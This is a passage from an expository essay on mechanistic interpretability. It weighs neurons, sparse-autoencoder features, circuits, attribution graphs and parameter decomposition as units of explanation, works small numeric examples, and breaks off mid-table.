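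In the toy model, the researchers also chose the features. Nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model, so the evidence for superposition there is indirect. Much of it consists of polysemantic neurons, which can have other causes. For example, if two features each have their own neuron and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, although the directions are still at right angles and nothing is in superposition. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found polysemantic neurons in networks with enough neurons for every feature. Random starting weights can push several features towards the same neuron, and training can leave them there. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a real model each cause accounts for.

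The argument against neurons can hold with or without superposition, because it requires only that features lie off the neuron axes, and a rotation alone would put them there. Superposition matters more for how researchers find the features. If rotation were the only cause, 512 directions would be enough for a layer of 512 neurons, but if the layer holds thousands of overlapping features, researchers need a method that can find more directions than the layer has dimensions.

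### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual method for finding these features is the sparse autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argues that superposition helps a network only if few features are present at a time, so it should be possible to find the features by looking for a set of directions that can rebuild every activation vector using just a few of them. In the 1990s, vision scientists used the same idea, called sparse dictionary learning, to break up natural images.

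An SAE has two halves. The *encoder* turns the activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers z, one for each entry in the dictionary:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

The *decoder* multiplies each entry's direction by its number and adds up the results:

ĥ = Dz + c

The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, U is the encoder's weight matrix, and b and c are biases. All of these are learned. The researchers run the original network on a large amount of text, record h at one chosen place, and train the SAE to minimise

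‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sparsity term, and the researchers choose λ to set how much it counts.

The triangle shows why reconstruction alone does not determine the code. Suppose the dictionary contains its three directions and the layer is at (1, 0). Because the three directions add up to zero, the codes z = (1, 0, 0), (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (2, 1, 1) all rebuild this point exactly. Their sparsity terms are λ, 2.5λ and 4λ, so training favours the first code, which uses a single direction. Researchers also hold the length of every dictionary direction at 1. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking all the numbers in z and lengthening the directions to compensate, without making the code any sparser.

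The sparsity term also pushes the SAE's values for every feature too low, because it adds up the sizes of the numbers in z. Counting the nonzero numbers instead would avoid this, but it would give the training procedure no slope to follow. If the true value is 1 and λ is 0.2, the loss is lowest when the SAE outputs 0.9, which gives 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19. Outputting the true value would give a loss of 0.2.

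The result is a list of directions without names. Researchers label them as they do neurons, by describing the passages that activate each one most strongly and testing how well the description predicts its activity on new text. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a good score shows that the label separates the passages that activate the feature from those that don't, but not that the feature has any effect on the model.

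*Steering* tests the effect directly. Researchers choose a new value for one feature, add the difference along its direction, and let the network carry on from there:

h′ = h + (new value − zᵢ)dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the feature's column of D. If a feature labelled "Korean text" has the value 0.2 and researchers set it to 5, they add 4.8 times its direction. If the model then starts writing in Korean, the direction influences the output as its label suggests. Such a change is often far larger than any the network would produce by itself, so steering shows what a direction can do more clearly than what it normally does.

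### From 4,000 features to 34 million

The method became prominent in October 2023, when Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied it to a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). Rabiza cites this study for the finding that people find features easier to interpret than neurons. Its dictionary had more than 4,000 features, about eight for each neuron in the layer. Anthropic's summary of the paper, also titled *Towards monosemanticity*, presents the result as evidence that there are better units of analysis than individual neurons. The comparison was fair to neurons in one respect, because they came from an MLP block, where the axes are privileged.

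In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues moved from this very small network to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial chatbot (*Scaling Monosemanticity*). They trained SAEs of three sizes on the residual stream in the middle of the model. The largest had about 34 million entries, of which roughly 12 million were ever active. Some features seemed to respond to security flaws in code, flattery, deception and attempts to gain power. Setting some of these to high values changed the chatbot's answers in the way their labels suggested.

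Shi and colleagues note that Templeton and colleagues tuned the strength of each intervention by hand and chose successful examples to present. The results show that an SAE can find directions with recognisable effects that nobody had thought to look for, but not how often features have such clear effects. The study examined the residual stream rather than an MLP block, so it doesn't compare features with neurons. The figure of 34 million is the size of the dictionary, which researchers choose in advance, and not a count of the model's features. Templeton and colleagues expected that they had found only a tiny fraction of what the model represents.

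Much of the later work fixed faults in the training. Shi and colleagues describe *gated* SAEs (2024), which decide separately whether a feature is present and how strong it is, so that the sparsity penalty no longer shrinks the values. Reconstruction improved, but raters who did not know the features' origin found them about as interpretable as before. *TopK* SAEs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the highest values for each input. With this design, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4. Only 7% of the entries were never active, compared with as much as 90% in large dictionaries trained without measures to keep entries active. Google DeepMind released more than 400 SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, using over a fifth as much computing power as training GPT-3.

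By 2025 researchers had a shared set of tests, SAEBench, which compares more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight scores. No design leads on all eight. *Matryoshka* SAEs, which must be able to rebuild the activations from the first part of the dictionary alone, led on five but were middling at combining accuracy with sparsity. SAEs remained a standard tool in 2026, especially for suggesting concepts nobody had specified in advance. However, simpler methods are often better at detecting a concept that researchers can name, and SAE features can split, merge or differ between training runs.

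### What the reconstruction misses

Researchers sometimes call the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct "dark matter". The three sizes of SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet each accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

Larger dictionaries help, but with diminishing returns. Shi and colleagues give a formula that Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted to one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The share of variance that a dictionary with n entries leaves unexplained is about

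0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

A dictionary with 16,000 entries leaves 31% unexplained, and one with a million leaves 22%. By this formula, even an infinitely large dictionary would leave 18.6%, though that figure extrapolates far beyond any dictionary researchers have trained. The errors also follow patterns. Engels and colleagues could predict most of the variation in their size from the activations, and larger dictionaries mostly had trouble with the same passages as smaller ones.

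The importance of the missing part depends on what it does, and variance is a poor guide to that. In one layer, a standard SAE used 593 dictionary entries for the area around a single high-variance direction, yet replacing the activation along that direction with values from other inputs barely changed the model's output, except at the first position in the text. Low-variance components can also have large effects. In a 2026 experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for various concepts into two parts. One part, typically 6 to 7% of the variance, was built from directions to which the model's choice of words was sensitive, and the other was the remainder. Replacing the small part with the corresponding part of another concept brought that concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was replaced.

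The missing 35% could therefore contain very little or a good deal of what drives the model's behaviour. Some direct evidence suggests that it contains a good deal. When Marks and colleagues (2025) deleted the part of the residual stream that their SAEs had failed to reconstruct, the model performed far worse. An explanation that cited only the SAE features would have left out something the model's behaviour depends on.

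Good reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE has found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 entries on it. Two popular designs accounted for about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in the dictionary. TopK, by contrast, recovered 99.9% of them in the same setting. Researchers who study a real model have no list of true directions to check against, so they cannot tell from reconstruction alone whether an SAE has found them.

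### Features that are curved or need several dimensions

Some features may need more than one direction. The months of the year are a natural candidate because they form a cycle. They can be placed 30 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, with December at 0 degrees, January at 30 and November at 330. January and November then have the same horizontal position, 0.87, so the horizontal axis alone does not distinguish them. Any other single axis gives some pairs of months the same position or spaces neighbouring months unevenly. Two dimensions give every month its own position, and "two months after November" becomes a turn of 60 degrees, to January.

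Engels and colleagues found circles like this for days and months in the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they replaced the part of the activation in the circle's plane with the same part from a different question. This had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer, so the plane carries information that the models use, but it doesn't show that the models calculate by going round the circle. The evidence from GPT-2 small is weaker because, although its circles are clean, it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, and nobody tested whether the circles influenced its answers.

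Defenders of single directions could reply that there are twelve ordinary features, one for each month, and that the circle is just the most space-efficient way to store them. Prieto and colleagues (2026) showed that compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features into a small space can also produce a circle.

Either way, an SAE breaks such shapes up. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) tested five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B and found that each dictionary entry responded to one stretch of a curve. On the curve for years, most of the dictionaries had some entries for the decade and others for the final digit. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* treats this as partly a success, since a sparse dictionary can still reveal the local structure of a curved feature. But a single entry shows only a small piece of the feature.

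Barez and colleagues respond by widening the definition of a feature to any geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on whether the model expresses it. This includes circles as well as straight lines. The unit may then be a group of dictionary entries, and researchers have to work out which entries belong together. Bhalla and colleagues could not recover the groups for days, colours and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing the entries' directions, but they could by checking which entries tended to be active on the same inputs.

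## The view that circuits are the units

Even a complete dictionary of features lists a network's parts without showing how they affect one another. On the circuit view, a part explains something only through its place in an organised whole, so an explanation should cite the group of connected parts that performs a given task. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, define a circuit as a subgraph of the network consisting of features and the weights that link them.

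One of their examples is the image classifier InceptionV1, which has neurons that respond to dog heads whichever way the dog is facing. The network has separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads, which inhibit each other over several layers, and then combines them. A network could also get such a neuron more crudely, by detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. Both kinds of neuron would respond alike to most photographs of dogs, so you have to look at the connections to know which method the network uses and how it would respond to a scrambled face.

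### Mechanistic explanation

Kästner and Crook take this approach from the life sciences, where a mechanistic explanation describes the parts of a system, what each part does, and how their organised activity produces the behaviour. They describe three activities that lead to such an explanation. *Decomposition* breaks the behaviour into smaller functions. *Localisation* assigns each function to a part of the system that may carry it out. *Recomposition* builds the system back up, using what researchers have learned about its functions.

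For example, to move blood round the body, the heart must push the blood and stop it flowing backwards. A biologist can localise the first function in the muscle and the second in the valves. An engineer who then builds a working artificial heart from a pump and valves has recomposed the heart's overall function.

Researchers usually repeat these steps many times, and they can break each part down further. A neuron can therefore be an epistemically relevant element at one level, and a circuit that contains it can be one at the level above. The circuit view conflicts with the neuron view only if someone claims that a neuron explains behaviour without its connections, or that a circuit explains behaviour without anyone knowing what its nodes do.

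### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

Kästner and Crook base their account on one long investigation, which Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others published in the online journal Distill in 2020 and 2021. The investigators began with single neurons, by which they meant channels. For each neuron in the first five convolutional layers, they made a *feature visualisation*, a picture that a program adjusts until it activates the neuron as strongly as possible. They labelled the neurons by what these pictures showed and sorted them into families, such as edges, lines, colour contrasts and curves. In the fifth layer, called 3b, the curve family had ten members, each responding most strongly to curves at a different orientation.

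A feature visualisation shows only what activates a neuron most. To find out what one of the ten does on ordinary photographs, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. Almost all the strong activations were on patches with curves. But the neuron was active on about 11% of patches, mostly weakly, and the labeller had noticed no curve in many of the weak cases. When the researchers weighted activations by size as well as frequency, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise. To support this, they visualised which earlier neurons had driven the response, and found faint curves in many of the patches labelled as unrelated. Their explanation is plausible, but this evidence uses the network to correct the human labels that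 were meant to check it.

Many of the photographs that activated this neuron most strongly showed clocks, so another possibility was that it detected clocks, or a limited set of curved objects, rather than curves in general. The investigators tested this with drawings, in which they could change one property at a time. Plain arcs produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average, and filling in or colouring the shapes made little difference. They also drew angles, since a neuron that responded to any line at the right slant would respond to those too. The neuron responded most strongly to angles whose two lines together came closest to its preferred curve, and the response grew as they rounded off the corner. But barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations, so "detects curves" describes the neuron only approximately.

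The researchers then traced the connections backwards. A neuron in 3b takes much of its input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, each connected to it by a 5-by-5 grid of weights. When the earlier detector's preferred orientation is similar to the neuron's, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the neuron in effect responds to a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. When the earlier detector has the opposite preferred orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. Rotating the preferred orientation also rotates the pattern of weights. By repeating this step back to the input, they found that edge detectors feed into rough line detectors, which feed into detectors for lines and small curves, which feed into the full curve detectors. This is the circuit of about 50,000 parameters that they could describe in a few sentences.

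How far the circuit extends depends on who is describing it. Kästner and Crook count five layers because they follow the whole path from the picture to the curve detectors. Olah and colleagues write that it "only spans two layers" because they are discussing the last step. The network also uses the curve detectors to build detectors for circles and spirals, and nothing in the weights marks where curve detection stops.

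Finally, the researchers recomposed the circuit. They set the weights of a blank network by hand, following the algorithm they had read off InceptionV1, and showed both networks the same drawings. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hand-built neurons approximated InceptionV1's across a range of radii and orientations. Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, one the hypothesis would very probably have failed if it were false. The match shows that the algorithm is enough to produce responses like these, but it can't show that InceptionV1 uses nothing else. Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they do not understand.

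Every node in this circuit is a neuron, so the best-known argument for circuits also supports treating neurons as units. The analysis worked because the neurons in these layers were mostly readable. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. They also found that the network spreads the information from a car-detecting neuron across several neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs, so the natural node for cars in that layer is a direction.

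*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders found more curve detectors, at orientations in the gaps between those of the known neurons. The original account was therefore incomplete even for curves, but this result does not show that it was wrong about the neurons it covered.

### A circuit of attention heads

Circuits became a common unit of analysis for language models too. In the standard early example, from 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this behavior to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others move that information to the end of the sentence, where it stops a third group from attending to "John". The third group attends to the remaining name, "Mary",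 and copies it to the output.

Wang and colleagues also found backup heads, which take over the copying when researchers ablate the heads that normally do it. Ablating one head at a time would therefore make the copying heads look less important than they are, which is a reason to study parts together. Wang and colleagues proposed tests of how faithful and complete a circuit is, and later researchers have argued about both.

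This circuit also explains little about the MLP blocks. Its nodes are whole attention heads, each of which may have other functions on other text.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

MLP blocks are hard to trace through because they contain a nonlinear function. Suppose an SAE finds a "Texas" feature before a block and an "Austin" feature after it. The first feature's contribution to the second depends on which of the block's neurons are active, and that depends on the rest of the input. Researchers get around this with a *transcoder*. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that a transcoder imitates an MLP block, producing the block's output from its input. The transcoder's features take the place of the block's neurons.

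Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a version called a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, the activations of that layer's features are

aˡ = JumpReLU(Eˡxˡ)

where E is a learned encoder matrix and JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer l adds up the contributions from every layer so far:

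ŷˡ = D¹→ˡa¹ + D²→ˡa² + … + Dˡ→ˡaˡ

Each D is a learned decoder matrix from one layer to another. Training minimises the squared difference between the estimated and true outputs, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next word as the original on half of a varied set of prompts that the original completed correctly but without high confidence. That is not good enough for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues make two adjustments for each prompt they study. They add *error nodes*, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, and they fix the attention patterns and the rescaling of vectors between blocks at their values in the original model. The adjusted model then reproduces the original's output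 exactly on that prompt.

It also makes the effect of one feature on another linear. The strength of the connection from an earlier feature to a later one is the earlier feature's activation times a fixed weight, and the later feature's input is the sum of the strengths of its incoming connections. An *attribution graph* records all the connections for one prompt, from its words to the likely next words.

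Even for a short prompt, these graphs can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune those that contribute little to the output. With their usual settings, pruning removes about nine nodes in ten and loses 20% of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and people then sort the nodes by hand into groups with related meanings.

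### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot, using a transcoder with 30 million features. They gave the model the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The model might have done the same, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

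In the attribution graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Features for the word "capital" activate another group that promotes naming a capital city. This group and the Texas features both feed into features that promote the word "Austin". Some invented numbers show how such a connection works. Suppose the Texas features have an activation of 2.0 and a weight of 0.6 to the Austin feature, the capital-naming features have an activation of 1.5 and a weight of 0.4, and the error nodes contribute −0.1. The Austin feature's input is then

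(2.0 × 0.6) + (1.5 × 0.4) − 0.1 = 1.7

If its threshold is 1, the feature is active. Without the Texas features, the input would be 0.5 and the feature would be silent.

The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

Because a graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues settled the labels and groups first, then tested the hypothesis by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the capital-naming ones, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital-naming features made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland,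 the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is the strongest evidence for the intermediate step. If the answer had depended only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, replacing Texas with California should not have produced the capital of California. The swap also shows the role of the Texas features in this question, which a list of features could not. These features presumably respond to many kinds of text about Texas, and only their connections show that here they pass on the answer to the first step.

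The interventions are less conclusive about the rest of the graph. The researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, which is outside their normal range. Their method also guaranteed some of the predicted effects on other features, so they place most weight on changes in the model's answers. The Dallas prompt is also one of their successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and write that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

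The graph treats the attention patterns as fixed, so it shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which a model completes an acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group" and the word "National" seems to have almost no influence. They suspect that it acts mainly by changing the attention patterns, an effect the graph leaves out.

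### Attribution graphs after 2025

Anthropic released an open-source library for making attribution graphs, and other researchers soon extended the method to new models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used the library on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each graph took from a few seconds to a minute or two to make, but the method requires transcoders that have already been trained. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applied the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes both images and text, and still relied on human experts to work out the final circuit.

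*DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in diffusion models, which make images by removing noise in many steps. Each graph explains one feature at one position and one step, not a whole image.

The graph can also describe the difference between two models. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares a model before and after it was trained to reason at length, and includes only features for what the training changed. One graph traces what led the trained model to write "Wait" and recheck its work after proposing 70 as an answer. The number 70 did not contribute meaningfully to that word, so the graph gives no evidence that the model had detected an error in the answer.

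Sorting the nodes into groups is the slowest part of the work, and in 2026 researchers began to automate it. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to do the grouping and compares the results with 15 graphs annotated by people. Its pipeline does not use information about how the features influence one another, which is a drawback if a part's role depends on its connections. *ADAG* computes an attribution profile for each node before grouping them, which fits the circuit view better.

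*ADAG* uses ordinary MLP neurons as its nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues had already pointed out that their procedure works with neurons in place of transcoder features. The circuit view therefore doesn't settle the dispute between neurons and features. Researchers still have to choose a circuit's nodes, and the graph is hard to read if those nodes are hard to interpret.

### Looking for units in the weights

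SAEs and transcoders derive their features from activations, whereas *parameter decomposition* looks for units in the weights. Its advocates argue that a transcoder replaces the network's calculations with ones of a different form, which makes it hard to trace the explanation back to the weights that perform the original calculations. They want to split the weights into parts that each carry out one piece of the network's algorithm.

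Dan Braun and colleagues proposed the first version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They required the parts to add up to the original weights (faithfulness), the network to need as few of them as possible for any one input (minimality), and each part to be simple. Later in 2025, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues reduced the computation the method needs. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), Bushnaq's version builds the parts from the simplest possible matrices and trains a second network to predict which parts the original network needs for each input.

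These simplest matrices are called rank-one. Each one reads a single direction v and writes to a single direction u. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and the input is (0.8, 0.3), the reading is 0.72. If u is (2, −1), the output is 0.72 times that, or (1.44, −0.72). A weight matrix W is then approximately a sum of such parts:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The sum may have more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can deal with superposition.

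*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) added a stricter test of which parts an input needs. The output must stay the same when any combination of the supposedly unneeded parts is removed, fully or partially. Removing them all together is not enough, because their effects can cancel out. If one part adds 1 to the output and another subtracts 1, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone does. There are too many combinations to check, so training uses random ones and ones that an optimiser has chosen to change the output as much as possible. The training objective also penalises the number of parts used, parts that are used too often, and any portion of the original weights that the parts leave out.

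Researchers can test parameter decomposition on toy models because they know which mechanisms it should find. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, describe a small network that processes 100 separate inputs. Parameter decomposition finds 100 mechanisms in the network's first matrix, one for each input. When Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted only the mechanisms that handle inputs 5, 10 and 15, they recovered exactly those three.

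Bushnaq and colleagues then decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, leaving out only the matrices that turn words into vectors and back. They found 9,972 parts in use, of which the model needed about 205 at each position in a text. In the attention blocks, most parts were spread over several heads. If these parts are the right units, the whole attention heads that Wang and colleagues used as nodes in their circuit are not.

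The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text when the leftover part of the weights is excluded. The last column gives the fraction of its training that the original model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

| Parts in use | Prediction error (original model: 2.71) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with the unneeded ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
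| Only the needed ones | 2.94 | 12% |

The shares of training look worse than the errors because models improve most early in training. The strict condition holds only in part. A search for the most damaging combination of removals had changed the model's output moderately after 20 steps, but after 160 steps the output no longer usefully resembled the original. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks would be undesirable anyway.

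Editing the weights gives more direct evidence that the parts are real. Vigouroux and Sharkey studied a 12-layer model that completes the Python line "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". They found parts specific to each completion and, in two pairs of them, swapped the directions the parts write to, rescaling them to match. The model then completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", while its predictions on most other text stayed almost the same. The method had not been trained to allow such swaps. This is an easy example, though, because it involves two short memorised phrases.

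By September 2026 researchers had moved on to much larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) trains decompositions on GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen-3-8b, which has about 8 billion parameters. One experiment covers all of GPT-2 small.

### Can networks be taken apart at all?

All of this assumes that a network has parts with different jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that if a network used all of its mechanisms equally on every input, nobody could separate it into functional units. Some critics think neural networks are like this, because they spread their processing over so many neurons.

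Kästner and Crook reply that distributed processing shows only that functions may not line up with the neurons and layers that programmers specified. The parts could still exist in another form, such as a direction or a circuit. They regard decomposability as a matter of degree, and think we can only find out how decomposable a given network is by trying to decompose it. They think the evidence so far, including the curve detectors, shows that modern networks are decomposable enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

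The first part of this reply is convincing. The three features in the toy model of superposition shared two neurons, yet each had its own direction. The curve detectors are weaker evidence about networks in general. They sit close to the input, where there are few layers to trace and the neurons are unusually easy to interpret. Even so, the researchers spent months studying the family, when they had expected to understand it in a week.

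Parameter decomposition gives some idea of how well a network separates into parts. Bushnaq and colleagues' model needs only about 2% of its parts at each position, but that figure alone is weak evidence because the training procedure rewards using few parts. Running the model on those parts alone raises its prediction error from 2.71 to 2.94. This increase is more informative, and it suggests that the network separates fairly well but not cleanly.

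Kästner and Crook add, following Zednik, that better methods keep letting researchers usefully decompose more systems. This is probably true, but it makes the objection hard to test, because anyone can blame a failure on the method rather than the network. The critics would have a stronger case if the unexplained share stopped shrinking as methods improved. Engels and colleagues found a levelling-off for larger SAE dictionaries, which is a hint of this, but the result comes from one kind of method applied to one layer.

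## The view that the right unit depends on the question

Although neurons, features and circuits each have advocates, pluralists hold that no unit is best in general, because the parts that matter depend on what someone needs to know. Zednik compares this to explaining why a diner raised an arm, which we can do by citing nerve cells, a calculation in the brain, or a wish to catch the waiter's eye. Zednik considers all three explanations legitimate and the elements they cite equally "real", but says the explanations are not equally useful to everyone.

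### What, why, how and where

Zednik sorts questions about a system using a scheme that the vision scientist David Marr set out in 1982. The running example is a program that uses a loan applicant's personal details to score how risky it would be for a bank to lend to them. The program learned from past applicants which details go with repaying on time.

Marr's *computational* level covers questions about what a system does and why. You explain what the loan program does by giving the rule that links its inputs (income, date of birth and address) to the score it produces. You explain why by showing that the rule matches something in the world, such as a tendency for people on low incomes to miss payments.

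An explanation at the *algorithmic* level describes the states and steps that take the system from input to output. Neurons, features and circuits all belong to this level.

The *implementational* level covers where the steps physically happen. Most networks run on standard chips, so people rarely ask about this, but Zednik gives cases where they would. After a fatal crash, investigators may need to recover data from a self-driving car's computer, and a bank customer may want to know which country's laws apply to the machine that stores their records. A neuron normally has no fixed place in the hardware, so "the 40th neuron in the third layer" doesn't identify a physical location. It can on neuromorphic chips, whose circuits are laid out like a neural network.

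### Four people and one loan program

| Person | Question | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Bank clerk | What does the program do? | The input fields, their formats, and which output to pass on |
| Applicant | Why did it rate me as risky? | The facts about the applicant that counted, such as a low income |
| Examiner | Why does it rate people as it does? | Whether it links a foreign place of birth with high risk |
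| Engineer | How does it reach a score? | The states between input and output |

A clerk who does not know that dates of birth are entered as year, month and day will get meaningless scores, even with a complete dictionary of the network's features.

The applicant, like the clerk, doesn't need to know about any internal unit. Suppose the program gives a high risk score of 0.794, and the score drops to 0.4 when the bank reruns the program with only the income increased. The applicant then knows that income made a large difference, without anyone looking at a neuron. Zednik describes this as "looking out" at the world instead of "looking inside" the system.

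The engineer does have to look inside the program. Zednik imagines that it combines details about people into its own categories, some of which roughly match character traits. An applicant who once fell for a Ponzi scheme might seem unremarkable to the bank's staff, but the program might class them as foolhardy and therefore risky. To change this, the engineer would have to find the category and work out how it affects the score.

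The examiner is a harder case. Zednik first assigns examiners why-questions but assigns them how-questions in the conclusion, and both can be right. If place of birth is one of the inputs, the examiner can change it and see whether the score moves. If the bank has left it out, the examiner has no field to change, but the network might still infer place of birth from an address and other details. A gap between the average scores of foreign-born and native-born applicants would not show that the network does this, because the gap could come from differences in income. Finding an internal state that tracks foreign birth and raises the score would be much better evidence. The examiner's job is the same in both cases, so the relevant elements depend on the question rather than the job.

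Zednik's framework explains why so many people can ignore the dispute over whether neurons or features are the right unit, but it doesn't settle that dispute, because both are answers to the engineer's question. Zednik thinks citing single activations or weights is rarely useful, since nobody can tell in advance whether changing one will alter everything or nothing. Yet in the image-generating networks that Zednik discusses, researchers could remove trees from a picture by switching off single units or small clusters.

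### Starting with a variable and looking for it

Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder start with the network's activations and then try to work out what each direction means. An engineer with a specific question can instead start by naming a variable and then check whether anything in the network plays its role.

Zednik describes an early example from 2018, in which Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues studied networks that evaluate sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). A network could work out the inner brackets first and hold −1 after reading the 3. Or it could keep a running total, flipping signs as needed, and hold 5 − 2 + 3 = 6 at that point. Hupkes and colleagues trained a second network, a *diagnostic classifier*, to read such values from the first network's activations, and the results fitted the running total better. But Zednik points out that a diagnostic classifier gives no clear way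 to change the network's behaviour. It may also pick up information that the activations contain but the network never uses.

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a stricter test as part of a theory called *causal abstraction*. Researchers write down a simple algorithm with named variables and choose a subspace of a layer, meaning one or more directions, that might play the role of one variable. In an *interchange intervention*, they run the network on two inputs, copy the subspace's value from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. If the subspace plays the variable's role, the network's output should change as the algorithm's output does when the variable's value is swapped in the same way.

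Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and we suspect that it works out S = a + b first. Its middle layer has two neurons:

h₁ = 0.6S − 0.8c

h₂ = 0.8S + 0.6c

The output is −0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂, which equals S + c. We run the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 7), then try three swaps.

| Run | Activations (h₁, h₂) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First input: 1, 2, 3 | (−0.6, 4.2) | 6 |
| Second input: 4, 5, 7 | (−0.2, 11.4) | 16 |
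| First input, with h₁ from the second | (−0.2, 4.2) | 5.92 |
| First input, with h₂ from the second | (−0.6, 11.4) | 16.08 |
| First input, with the position along (0.6, 0.8) from the second | (3.0, 9.0) | 12 |

If a swap replaces S, the network should add the second input's 4 + 5 to the first input's 3 and return 12. Only the swap along the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 12, so that direction plays the role of S and neither neuron does.

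In a real network nobody knows the direction beforehand, so Geiger and colleagues search for it by training a rotation of the layer's axes until the swaps give the predicted outputs. They then check it on new pairs of inputs. The search has to stay within simple mappings such as rotations, because almost any algorithm can pass the test if the mappings can be arbitrarily complex. The network itself produced each swapped value on some input, which is an advantage over much steering.

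The main drawback is that researchers find only the variables they thought to look for. Zednik makes the same complaint about diagnostic classifiers, which require researchers to have a detailed idea of the programs a network might be running. Sparse autoencoders are more useful when researchers do not yet have a hypothesis.

### Words and their positions

Some questions require a unit made of two parts. If a language model represented a sentence by adding up one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector, so the vector would not show who was chasing whom. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks pair each word with its position. They call the word a *filler* and the position a *role*, and give each a vector.

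The pairing uses the *tensor product*, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and arranges the results in a grid. Let "cats" be (2, 1), "dogs" (1, 3), subject (1, 0) and object (0, 1), and leave out the verb. Adding the grids for cats-as-subject and dogs-as-object gives

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 3 |

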